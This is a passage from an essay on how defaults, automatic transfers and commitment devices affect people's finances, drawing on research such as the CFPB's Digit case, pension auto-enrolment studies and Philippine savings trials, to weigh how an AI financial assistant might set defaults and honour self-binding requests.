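Digit advertised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee", promising to reimburse customers if an overdraft occurred. In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law, found these claims deceptive. The transfers routinely caused overdrafts, customers complained daily, and the company often refused to repay the fees. Digit had received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests since 2017.

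The CFPB alleged that Digit knew its algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information, and that 1–2% of users had incurred overdrafts because of the service, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine*. Stale information could cause an overdraft if, for example, the app read a customer's balance as $240 and a $225 car payment left the account before the app's $30 transfer went through. The transfer would take her balance to −$15, and her bank would charge a fee.

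A 1–2% error rate might be tolerable if a service warned customers about it and always paid for the damage. Digit gave its customers a guarantee instead, so they had less reason to keep extra money in the account or check the balance before a bill came due.

The CFPB also found that from about mid-2017 Digit kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings after telling them it would keep none. Digit therefore stood to gain from larger transfers, while a customer whose transfer was too large faced the overdraft fee.

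The order barred Digit from misrepresenting the tool and fined it $2.7 million. It also required Digit to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had wrongly refused, according to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* page. If a typical overdraft fee was $34, that sum would cover about 2,000 fees, a small fraction of the requests. Digit may already have paid most of the others, and some may have been unfounded. The sum is also a minimum, so it is a poor measure of the overdrafts' total cost to customers.

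Digit didn't admit the allegations. Its parent company, the lender Oportun, bought it in December 2021. In its annual report for 2025, filed with the US securities regulator on *Form 10-K*, Oportun maintains that Digit's practices fully complied with the law. Oportun still sells the tool, now called Set & Save.

The order was to run for five years, until August 2027, and appears to remain in force. The CFPB did rescind multiple consent orders in 2025, according to *Consumer Financial Services*, a law firm's review of the year (Rose-Smith, Tayman and colleagues, 2026). When the CFPB ended an order against the lender Enova in September 2025, it added a notice to its original announcement of the case. The Digit announcement has no such notice, the CFPB's docket for the case lists nothing after 2022, and Oportun's annual report doesn't mention an early end.

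### Refusals, offsets and mistakes

Among the people in the FCA advice trial who didn't use the adviser, 54% said they wanted to make their own decisions, 21% said they could make better ones than the algorithm, and 22% thought the adviser was too expensive. Many of that 22% were presumably in the groups that had to bid. The 21% were mistaken, because they could at best match the algorithm, and an assistant can correct that mistake by showing both totals. More arithmetic won't address a wish to decide for oneself, which isn't a mistake about interest. If the woman with two cards declines the cheaper plan because she wants to decide for herself, the assistant should leave her payments alone and raise the matter again only if something changes, such as one of the rates.

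When she accepts a change, the assistant still has to check that it helped. A higher automatic payment may just replace one she would have made by hand, or it may create a cost in another account. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a study by Medina in which reminders helped people avoid credit card late fees but led them to pay more in overdraft fees. An assistant should therefore judge its work by her total debt and fees across all accounts, not by whether she accepted its plan or how much money it moved.

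Oportun's own figures for its savings tool fail that test. The company reports that customers have set aside more than $12.5 billion since 2015, an average of over $1,800 each a year. It doesn't estimate how much they would have saved anyway, or whether they borrowed more in the meantime. These gaps matter because the interest alone wouldn't cover Digit's fees. Someone who saves $1,800 evenly over a year has an average balance of about $900, which earns $36 at 4%, while the fees came to $60. The tool is worth having only for people who would otherwise have saved less, and we can't tell from total deposits how many of them there are.

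The cost of mistakes tends to fall on the people with the least money to spare. In the card experiment, customers who gave up on automatic payments because the lender hid the minimum had lower incomes and credit scores, on average, than other customers. They paid any late fees that followed, while the lender and the regulator that had designed the change paid nothing. In the advice trial, no subject could lose money by following the adviser, because its answers were always right and the debts weren't real. That is another reason not to use the trial's high acceptance rate to predict how often people would follow assistants that can make mistakes.

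The larger the overdraft fee, the surer an assistant should be before it moves money. Suppose it could send an extra $100 to a 24% card today or wait until next month. Waiting would cost the user $2 in interest. If an overdraft would cost her $34, paying today is worthwhile only if the chance of causing one is below about 1 in 17. A savings transfer has to be much safer. Oportun's totals imply an average transfer of about $11, which earns less than 4 cents in a month at 4%, so on interest alone the chance of an overdraft would have to be below about 1 in 900. If the provider automatically refunded every overdraft fee the assistant caused, the provider would bear that risk instead of the user and would have good reason to estimate it carefully.

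## Automatic enrolment in pensions

Employers were moving workers' money by default long before savings apps did. In an opt-in pension, a new employee has to fill in a form before her employer deducts contributions from her salary. Under *automatic enrolment*, her employer deducts them from the start unless she fills in a form to decline. She has the same options either way, and the two arrangements differ only in what happens if she does nothing. Many people do nothing, whether because the form takes effort, they mean to deal with it later, they haven't noticed the deduction, or they assume the employer picked the arrangement because it is good for them.

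UK law has required employers to enrol eligible workers in a pension since 2012, starting with the largest firms, and a US law now requires most new workplace plans to enrol workers automatically. Economists have followed some of these workers for years, across changes of job and through their credit records. They can therefore check whether people end up with more money overall, a test that the savings app's figures failed.

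### The early finding

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) made the power of defaults famous. It studied a large US health care and insurance firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) in April 1998. A 401(k) is the usual US workplace pension, in which each employee has her own account. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) reanalysed the firm's data and found that 49.1% of employees who had to opt in participated, compared with 85.9% of those who had to opt out.

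The firm set the default contribution at 3% of salary. Many new employees kept both that rate and the default fund, though few earlier employees had chosen that combination. It wasn't especially good, because the firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary. Someone earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% received $600 a year from the firm when she could have had $1,200.

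Inertia could therefore lower saving as well as raise it. Suppose half the staff join an opt-in plan and contribute 7% of pay on average, while 86% stay in an automatic plan at 3%. Average saving across all staff is 3.5% of pay under the opt-in plan and 2.6% under the automatic one. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's warning, based on simulations, that automatic enrolment might lower total 401(k) savings after only a few years.

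In its review of earlier research, *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that automatic enrolment at this firm raised average contributions by 1.1% of income among employees with three to fifteen months' service, and that the increase had shrunk to 0.5% at 26 months.

### Why the gain shrinks

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine US firms that introduced automatic savings policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the steady contribution rate that, at a 5% return, would have produced the pension money she kept after leaving. The difference in this rate between the two groups is the rise in saving that would last if everyone moved between employers with the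 same policy and behaved the same way at each.

At the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, saving rose by 0.6% of income, or $240 a year for someone earning $40,000. Two firms already had automatic enrolment and added automatic increases, which raise an employee's contribution by 1% of income each year unless she declines. Saving there rose by 0.2% of income. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6% of income. The older method, which uses first-year contributions and assumes that 85% of people accept the increases, would have given 2.6%.

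One reason for the gap is that people outside the automatic plans catch up. They join later or raise their contributions faster, and most of the rises under automatic increases would have happened anyway. Many employees also refuse the increases. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. These rates may be unusually low, since the pension company Vanguard found that 63% of employees in its plans accepted after one year. When Choi and colleagues substituted Vanguard's rates, the gain from automatic increases alone rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of income, but this optimistically assumes that none of the additional increases would have happened otherwise.

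The rest of the loss comes when people change jobs. Many employers let workers keep matching contributions only after a few years' service, so those who leave early forfeit some or all of that money. Leavers also withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. Some had no choice, because during the study period an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the money to its owner. Someone earning $40,000 who contributes 3% and leaves after nine months has paid in $900. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts like this, and the average share withdrawn was 9 percentage points higher among people hired under the automatic policies.

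Nine firms are a small sample, but *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found a similar pattern in data from over 100 US plans and a representative UK panel. Automatic enrolment raised participation and contributions after 12 months, as earlier studies had found, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest. It also made savings considerably less unequal, so a modest average gain can include a larger gain for people who would otherwise have saved very little.

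Automatic enrolment also does not seem to create a habit of saving. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Choukhmane (2019) followed UK workers who moved to an employer with an opt-in pension. Those whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new plan than colleagues whose previous employer had not, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay.

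### What it costs to leave

In Choukhmane's model, a switching cost of about $250 explains the inertia. This covers everything that makes people slow to act, including paperwork, attention and the effort of working out a better rate. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars because economists reasoned that anyone who gave up a large employer match to avoid one form must find the form very burdensome.

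Much of that match isn't lost, though. Under the plan that adds 50 cents per dollar up to 6% of pay, an employee who earns $40,000 and wants to save $2,400 over two years can contribute 3% each year and collect $600 from the firm both times. She can also contribute nothing in the first year and 6% in the second, and collect the same $1,200 then. If she stays with the firm, the delay costs her only the return on a year's savings, so a fairly small obstacle is enough to explain why she waits.

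A fixed cost of $250 weighs more on someone earning $20,000 than on someone earning $100,000. In the draft's model, this is why automatic enrolment raises retirement wealth mainly for the lowest earners and hardly at all for most people. An assistant that can fill in the form for its user removes much of this cost, so it can't assume that she will react to its defaults as employees reacted to their employers'.

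### Pension saving and household debt

A pension contribution reduces take-home pay, and a household may borrow to make up the difference. Researchers could test this unusually well when the UK introduced automatic enrolment. The regulator gave about 160,000 employers with 2 to 29 staff different starting dates between 2015 and 2017, based on the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers. Those digits are effectively random, so researchers could compare similar employees who had been in a pension for different lengths of time.

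Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, linked the pension records to credit files. Over the first 41 months, each additional month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average employee's pension and £7 to her unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. The extra debt offsets about a fifth of the extra pension saving. Each month also raised her chance of having a mortgage by 0.05 percentage points.

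The comparison looks less favourable if one counts only the employees' own money. According to an earlier version of the study, employees supplied only £13 to £15 of the monthly saving, and employers and tax relief supplied the rest. Employees were borrowing about half of what they gave up. That can still be a good bargain, because £14 of an employee's pay became roughly £36 in her pension. But if she borrowed the £14 at 24% a year and never repaid it, while the pension grew at 5%, the debt would exceed the pension money in the sixth year.

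After 41 months, however, the share of people with a loan default in the previous six years had fallen by 1.6 percentage points, or 13% of its starting level, and credit scores had risen modestly. This is evidence that the deductions weren't pushing many people into financial trouble. Beshears and colleagues can't tell whether employees borrowed because they felt richer, because they were buying homes, or because they didn't notice that their pay had shrunk and kept spending as before. An assistant with access to all of a user's accounts could often tell which reason applied.

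An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no statistically significant change in debt after automatic enrolment. Its sample was much smaller than the UK study's, and its margin of error allowed for extra debt, excluding car loans and first mortgages, of up to 28% of the additional contributions. The UK estimate falls within that range, so the two results are compatible.

### Defaults that suit few people

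Joining most of these plans is a good idea for most employees because the employer adds money. A German reform shows what happens when the case for joining is weak. Since 2013, Germany has automatically enrolled people who start a "mini-job", a very low-paid form of employment, in the public pension scheme. They can leave by signing a one-page form. Their employer pays into the scheme at the same rate whether they stay or leave, so they don't give up a matching contribution by leaving.

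According to Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, a worker earning €450 a month in 2013 paid 3.9% of her earnings, about €17.55, in pension contributions. A full year of contributions cost her about €211 and added 93 cents a month to her eventual pension. She would have to draw that pension for almost 19 years to get her money back, without discounting for the delay before it started. At 65, women could expect to live about 21 more years and men about 18.

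Automatic enrolment raised participation in the first month of a job by 23 percentage points, from about 6% to 29%. This is a large effect, but about 70% of workers still opted out at once. Among workers who started jobs both before and after the reform, and so faced both defaults, 63% never enrolled and 17% followed whichever default applied.

Some workers who stayed enrolled had good reason to. A worker who is one month short of the five years needed for any public pension gains a lot by enrolling, and the default had a stronger effect on people close to such thresholds. But its effect was also almost twice as large among the roughly one in four people surveyed who were wrong about whether they were enrolled. Of the workers enrolled after the reform, 49% were short of cash, about the same share as among mini-job workers generally, so those who could least afford the deduction were no more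 likely than others to avoid it.

The pattern was similar at a UK company whose default suited almost nobody. Beshears, Guo and colleagues examined the records of 671 people hired there in 2006 and 2007. The company enrolled them at a contribution rate of 12% of pay. It matched none of that first 12%, but matched the next 6% pound for pound.

Someone on the median salary of £28,700 who contributed 12% for two years would put in £6,888 and receive no match. If she contributed 6% in one year and 18% in the other, she would put in the same total and the company would add £1,722. Someone who needed the cash could have cut her contributions to 4%. The 12% rate was therefore a poor choice for nearly everyone, though the plan's rules may have made it right for a few.

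Most employees soon left the 12% default. After three months 35% had never moved from it, and after a year 25%, compared with roughly half in plans with lower defaults. Of those who had left, 74% chose a lower rate, and 31% of all employees were at exactly 4%. Employees were less likely to change the default investments, and after a year 66% had never done so. (US pension law, for example, has special rules for default investments.) Beshears and colleagues suggest that employees had some idea how much they wanted to save but little idea how to invest it, or that the default investments were close to what they needed.

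The employees still contributing 12% after a year earned about a third less than the pattern among their colleagues would predict. Lower earners who opted out moved further from 12%, on average, than higher earners did, which suggests that the rate didn't suit them better. If lower earners were keener to leave but did so less often, something was making it harder for them to act, such as procrastination or a lack of financial knowledge. The company is a single case with no comparison group, but the German workers and Choukhmane's model both give reason to expect the same elsewhere. A low opt-out rate among poorer users is therefore not proof that they like a default, because they may find it harder to leave.

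### What staying or leaving reveals

Leaving a default takes action, so it is fairly good evidence of what someone wants. Staying is weak evidence, because some people stay because they are content and others because they never opened the letter. This makes it hard to say whether automatic enrolment does people good. Supporters of nudging often say that a default should leave people better off as judged by themselves, but an employee who would stay out of an opt-in plan and stay in an automatic one seems to have judged enrolment both worse and better than not enrolling.

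Economists call the default a *frame*, a feature of the situation that can change what people choose without changing which option is better for them. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way of handling frames. Under their proposal, the pension counts as better for a person if she picks it over the extra pay under every frame. If her choice changes with the frame, they draw no conclusion unless there is separate evidence that one of the frames misled her. In that case, they disregard what she chose under that frame.

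This rule avoids replacing her opinion with the economist's, but it often gives no answer. Suppose the woman with two credit cards would accept either a screen pre-filled with $300 and $300 or one pre-filled with $540 and $60. The rule can't rank the two plans for her. Worse, an observer usually sees each person under only one frame and so doesn't know whose choices would change under another.

Another approach is to model why people stay with the default. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, consider several explanations, including the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number one has been shown). The explanation matters because it determines what counts as a loss. If an employee gives up a $600 match because dealing with the form would really cost her $700 in time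 and worry, she was right to leave it alone, and a default that spares her the form is worth a lot to her. If she just kept putting the form off, the $700 is a sign of procrastination and shouldn't count as a cost to her.

Both employees have the same record. Bernheim and colleagues accordingly find that the best default depends on the explanation for that record and on which of a person's choices the economist treats as relevant to that person's welfare. They find fairly robust reasons to set the default at either the highest rate the employer matches or zero.

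In the model in Choukhmane's 2019 draft, the best pension policy also depends on the policymaker's values. Opt-in pensions are best if the policymaker is exactly as patient as the workers and has no special concern for those on low incomes. If the policymaker is more patient than the workers, or gives extra weight to low earners, a default contribution near the top of the employer's match is better. The case for automatic enrolment therefore depends partly on how patient people ought to be, or on who matters most, and neither question can be settled with data on who opted out.

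### Learning from people who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck look for people whose choice doesn't depend on the default. Their method needs neither a full theory of inertia nor two observations of the same person, but it does need four assumptions:

- The default doesn't alter which option is better for anyone.
- Chance, or something close to it, determines who faces which default.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
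- A default only ever attracts people towards itself, so nobody joins an opt-in plan but would leave an automatic one out of contrariness.

In one example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. The 40% acted against a default of "no", so they would also give permission if the default were "yes". Likewise, the 35% who opted out would refuse under either default. The remaining 25% follow the default. Among the 75% whose choice doesn't depend on the default, 40 out of 75, or 53%, want to give permission.

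| Group | Data-sharing example | Employees at the US firm |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes under either default | 40% | 49.1% |
| Say no under either default | 35% | 14.1% |
| Follow the default | 25% | 36.8% |
| Share saying yes among those who ignore the default | 53% | 77.7% |

The right-hand column applies the same steps to the firm that Madrian and Shea studied. More than three-quarters of the employees who ignored the default preferred to be in the pension. For the whole workforce, the four assumptions alone give only a range, between 49.1% and 85.9%. The lower figure is correct if everyone who followed the default preferred to be out, and the higher figure if they all preferred to be in.

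Goldin and Reck narrowed the range by estimating how many default-followers want the pension. The estimate was 71% when they assumed that default-followers have the same preferences as other employees of the same age, sex, race and income. It fell to 56% when they assumed that people follow the default because they have little at stake. These assumptions imply that 75% and 69% of all employees, respectively, want the pension. A majority probably wants it either way, which supports the default, but the employees whose enrolment depends on the default are the least likely to want it.

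Some refusals also look sensible. Among employees under 30 earning less than $20,000, most of those who ignored the default preferred to stay out. Employees could keep the firm's matching contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least keen on the pension were also the most likely to leave before then. Treating every refusal as short-sighted would therefore misjudge many of these people.

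The most doubtful assumption is that people who make the same choice under either default have chosen well. Someone with a strong present bias might refuse the pension under both defaults and regret it at 65. The method would count that refusal as a genuine preference for staying out, because it corrects only for the influence of the default and not for other mistakes.

A company could apply the method to an assistant by varying at random which plan the assistant pre-fills for each user. It would learn roughly how many users want each plan, but only the odds for any one user who had tapped "accept". If she resembled the default-followers at the US firm, there would be a 29% to 44% chance that she would prefer not to be in the pension. Even at 29%, if she would pay $5 to avoid a question, asking is worthwhile whenever the wrong default would leave her more than about $17 worse off, and a pension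 contribution usually involves far more than that.

### Requiring a choice

An employer can also set no default and require every new employee to say yes or no. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that did this. Requiring a choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in plan. Three months after being hired, employees were saving in a pattern that would have taken thirty months to emerge under opt-in. Many people in opt-in plans evidently want to save but haven't got round to it.

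Using a theoretical model, Carroll and colleagues find that requiring people to choose, rather than giving them a default, is best when they are very prone to procrastinate and want very different savings rates from one another. Poor financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment instead.

Suppose that being at the wrong contribution rate costs an employee $20 a month, that choosing a rate takes effort she values at $50, and that people who dislike their default take a year to change it. Someone in the wrong default loses $290 in her first year. If the default suits nine employees in ten, the average loss is $29 per employee, compared with $50 if everyone has to choose. If it suits only half of them, the average loss is $145, and requiring a choice is much better.

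Changing either of the other conditions reverses that result. If people left an unsuitable default at once, the default would cost each of them only the $50 of effort, or an average of $25 per employee when it suits half the staff. If half of the employees required to choose picked a wrong rate and kept it for the year, the required choice would cost an average of $170 per employee, more than the default.

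The right amount to save, unlike the best order for repaying debts, depends on a person's job prospects, debts, family and age. People know more about these than about compound interest, so an assistant should usually ask them how much they want to save. It can then apply a default to how the money is invested, since even the employees who firmly rejected a 12% contribution mostly kept the default investments.

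German mini-jobs are a harder case. Workers' interests differ widely, which favours requiring them to choose. A yes-or-no question at hiring would take a minute, and workers would learn that they had a decision to make. But a good answer depends on how long the worker expects to live and how close she is to a qualifying threshold, and many would have to guess. An assistant that could read her contribution record could tell her whether she was near a threshold before asking her to choose. Without that help, a default might serve her better than a guess. For a worker who is short of cash and nowhere near a threshold, though, the better default was probably the one Germany abolished in 2013.

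## People who ask in advance to be held to a plan

Some people choose a rule for themselves and ask someone else to enforce it, unlike staff whose employer enrols them in a pension. Suppose a user with a large debt on a 24% card tells her assistant in January to send an extra $100 to the card on 1 March, and to refuse if she tries to cancel. If she then tries to cancel, the assistant has two conflicting instructions from her. Economists call an arrangement like this, in which a person restricts her own later choices, a *commitment device*.

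### A plan made in January and dropped in March

Present bias is the usual explanation for wanting such a device. Suppose the user counts anything that happens today at its full value but multiplies the value of anything later by 0.7, no matter how much later. In March, she can either spend $100 on a weekend away that is worth exactly $100 to her, or put it toward the extra payment and owe about $127 less a year later.

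In January, when both outcomes are in the future, the weekend counts for $70 and the smaller debt for $89, so she plans to pay. On 1 March the weekend is immediate and counts for $100, while the smaller debt still counts for $89, so she cancels. Her income, the card and the weekend are all as she expected in January.

A $12 penalty, charged as soon as she cancelled, would get her to pay the card, because the weekend would then be worth only $88 to her. But to set the penalty in January, she has to predict how strongly she will favour the present. If she thinks she will multiply later benefits by 0.75, she will expect to value the smaller debt at $95 and conclude that a $6 penalty is enough. In March the weekend is worth $94 to her after the penalty and the smaller debt only $89, so she takes the weekend and loses the $6 as well. John (2018) uses a model of this kind in *When Commitment Fails*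 to show that people who only partly recognise their bias choose penalties that are too small, and would be better off with no commitment.

### Savings under lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a commitment device with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, selected at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings total she had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but 202 of those offered it (28.4%) opened one.

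After a year, the offer had raised average savings by 411 pesos (about $8) compared with clients who received no offer or visit. That was 81% of clients' initial savings, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't differ significantly from the result for a third group, whom marketers had visited and encouraged to save in ordinary accounts. The evidence is firmer on how many people saved more. Clients offered the lock were 6.4 percentage points more likely than those in the third group to increase their savings by over 20%.

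About half of the people who opened a locked account never made a second deposit. Clients left the money in for another term in 109 of the 110 cases where an account reached its unlock date. They were free to withdraw it, so this could be a strong endorsement of the lock. But many may have had little reason to go back to the bank, because half of all the accounts held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2.

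### Penalties that were too small

John ran a later trial in the same part of the Philippines with 913 people, mostly on low incomes. Bank marketers helped them write a savings plan and offered them a free ordinary account. The marketers then offered half of them, selected at random, an account that required regular instalments. Clients who took this account set their own penalty, subject to a minimum, and paid it if they fell three instalments behind. Another quarter could choose the same kind of lock that Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

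Of the people offered the instalment account, 27% opened one. By the dates people had set for their goals, the account had raised average savings by 429 pesos (about $10), nearly three times the effect of the lock. But 55% of those who opened one defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

Bad luck explains few of these defaults. Of the 63 people who defaulted, 35 (31% of all account holders) made no deposit after the opening one. Emergencies such as illness or flood damage struck people in the sample at a rate of only about 2.8% a week. Four-fifths of account holders had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which fits the mistake in the $6 example. John also found that, among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those who reported strong temptation tended to avoid the account, which fits the same mistake. The marketers' persuasion may also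 have led some people to sign up and soon regret it.

Other commitment devices have similar records. John cites a trial in which 66% of the smokers who staked their savings on passing a nicotine test failed it. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,248 people that offered contracts for gym attendance. The contracts increased exercise, but decisions to sign them partly reflected mistaken beliefs and inconsistent judgements of their worth. A request to be bound is therefore less reliable evidence of what someone wants on reflection than it first appears. A smoker who fails may still benefit from having tried, and two-thirds of the people who completed John's instalment plan applied to do it again.

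An assistant should be warier of a request for a fine than of a request for a delay, because a user who misjudges herself loses money to a fine but only time to a delay. If the assistant administers fines, its provider shouldn't keep them. John sent the penalties to charity because people in the area distrusted banks, and the product would have looked like a trap if the bank had profited from its clients' failures.

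### Limits that people kept

People seem more willing to keep limits on their phone use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, followed 1,933 US adults in 2020 and let about 60% of them, selected at random, set daily time limits on their apps. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set ones strict enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits cut the time people spent on social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

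Only 23% had said at the start that they were moderately or very interested in setting limits. The surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the feature would have had less effect without this help. An assistant that waits for users to propose a commitment device will therefore miss many who would like one. But if the assistant proposes one, it has to check that the user wants to be held to it and hasn't just accepted a suggestion.

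The experiment also varied how hard it was to get past a limit. Some participants could extend their time at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some couldn't extend it that day at all. Anyone could abandon the limits permanently, and about 4% did. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, explain that people may abandon a tool that is too rigid, while one that is too easy to relax hardly restrains them. They have not yet published a comparison of the delays. A field experiment with 280 people, cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), supports using a pause. The app One Sec made users wait briefly before opening other apps and let them change their minds, and over six weeks they opened those apps 57% less.

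A delay can keep the user from spending the $100 on the weekend away. Suppose the assistant releases the money two days after she asks, and she thinks of "today" as lasting less than two days. The weekend is then in the future again and counts for $70 against $89, so she keeps to the plan. If her car has broken down and a $100 repair is worth $200 to her, the repair counts for $140 even with the wait, so she asks for the money. With a $12 penalty instead of a delay, she could also have repaired the car, but she would have paid $12 for making a sensible decision.

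AI assistants have so far mostly reminded people of their plans. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-week test of one such assistant with 22 people. Users stated what they meant to do at their computers and answered a question or two about it. The assistant then compared their screens with that intention every two seconds and notified them when they strayed. Users were off task 10.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% with a simple reminder tool. However, a language model estimated those percentages, so it may have made some of the same errors as the assistant.

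Users could dismiss the notifications, as people had asked in earlier interviews. One interviewee described switching off a website blocker to study and then wasting more time than before. The assistant misjudged about one case in eight on a test set built for the study. That error rate is tolerable when a mistake causes an unnecessary notification, but much less so when it blocks a payment.

Delegation can bind people more tightly. In some group games, players choose an agent beforehand to make their moves and can't change course during the game. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, describes such delegation as a form of commitment. In one of these experiments, though, most players said afterwards they would rather play for themselves, possibly because the agents had left them with very unequal winnings.

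### Whether January should bind March

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard image of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The crew serve Ulysses by disobeying his order to release him, because he gave his original instructions with a clear head and knew the song would make him try to reverse them.

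The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a harder case in the 1980s. A pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she demands it, and she later does. She can now judge better than before how much it hurts, but the pain may also keep her from considering reasons that she will care about again the next day.

One argument for following the earlier request is that the person who made it could weigh both periods evenly. Economists often take this view. John, for example, measures welfare from the planning stage to avoid favouring any one period. But that is a convention for scoring outcomes, and it doesn't establish that the planner has authority over the person who has to carry out the plan. Making the plan is also easier than carrying it out, since the user gives up nothing in January.

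Another argument is based on freedom. Schelling complained that the law helps people bind themselves to others by contract but offers little help to those who want to bind themselves for their own good. If an assistant always obeys the latest instruction, its user isn't free to bind herself to a plan, and she may value that freedom more than being able to cancel.

The reply is that a person may know more later than when she made the plan. In John's follow-up survey, 45% of people reported at least one emergency in the previous six months, and few of them could have planned for it. A person can also change her mind without an emergency or temptation. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise not to do so even if he later asks her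 to. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke it.

The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. But if they are the same person, he can release her, because the promise was made to him. If they are different enough that he can't, then the young man was deciding what to do with someone else's land. Either way, his earlier request gives her a weaker reason to refuse him than Ulysses gave his crew. Ulysses had predicted that he would beg to be released and what would cause it, and he would be free once the ship had passed the Sirens.

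An assistant will rarely know why a user wants to cancel. If she agreed in January to a waiting period, the assistant has less need to find out. During the wait, the assistant overrides her March choice, but only for a few days and with permission she gave in advance. If she still wants to cancel when the wait ends, she has withdrawn the January instruction by the process she agreed to, and the assistant no longer has her permission to refuse.

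### What the assistant would need

The assistant first needs a dated record in which she accepts that it will later refuse her, and some assurance that she wrote it herself, rather than a partner who shares the account. A remark like "I really should spend less" isn't enough. A delay before the arrangement begins is also useful because it gives her time to back out. John's bank collected opening deposits a week after clients signed up, and 45 of the 159 people who had signed up for the instalment account never paid, which let them drop out at no charge. The assistant should also leave most of the planning to her, because people in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) who worked with more elaborate chatbots were less committed to their goals.

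The record is useless if the assistant no longer has it in March. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines AI agents that promise things their set-up doesn't allow, and asks whether an agent has saved anything and will still be running when the promise comes due. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations should decline the request.

It has to be just as clear which payments the request covers and what the assistant may refuse to do. Broad restrictions tend to block things people want. In a survey of 606 YouTube users reported in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), about half of the changes people wanted concerned the kind of videos they watched and only about a third concerned the amount, so a time limit would often not have made the change they wanted. If the user can still move the $100 through her bank's own app, the assistant is only withholding its help. That may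 be enough for her. In the trial by Ashraf and colleagues, 167 of the 202 account holders bought a locked money box that they could easily have broken open.

The arrangement should end on a set date rather than when she reaches a target. Of the 62 clients in that trial who chose a target, only six reached it within a year. In John's trial, 2 of 39 did, and the others risked leaving their money in the bank until inactivity fees used it up. When the date arrives, the assistant should ask her whether she wants to renew it and treat silence as a no.

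She also needs a way out of the plan that is always available but takes time. Both Philippine banks allowed early withdrawals for a short list of reasons, with documents such as a hospital bill or a death certificate. No client in either trial made such a withdrawal in the first six months, despite the emergencies that people reported to John. Some emergencies, such as losing a job, weren't on the list, and the paperwork may have been too much trouble for a few dollars. Letting her leave after a delay, without giving a reason, avoids both problems and means she doesn't have to justify herself to an AI assistant.

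The right length for the delay is uncertain. Twenty minutes may outlast the urge to open Instagram, but the appeal of a weekend away could easily last for days. A longer wait would outlast more temptations but do more harm in an emergency, so she should keep some money immediately available outside the arrangement.

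## Sunstein's proposal for AI that steers consumers

Most people who make choices that harm them never ask anyone to hold them to a plan. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, proposes AI systems, which he calls *choice engines*, that would steer them towards better choices anyway, while usually leaving them free to refuse. His proposal extends an argument for libertarian paternalism that he and the economist Richard Thaler made in 2003, and most objections to the proposal were first made against that argument.

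### The cafeteria argument

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange it to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or at random. The food has to go in some order, and nobody would defend the last two plans, so she should choose the first. Thaler and Sunstein think even committed libertarians should accept this, since she forces nobody to take anything.

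Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), a longer version of the argument, adds a fourth plan, in which the cafeteria director gives customers what they would choose on their own. But if people take whatever comes first, they may have no settled choice for her to copy.

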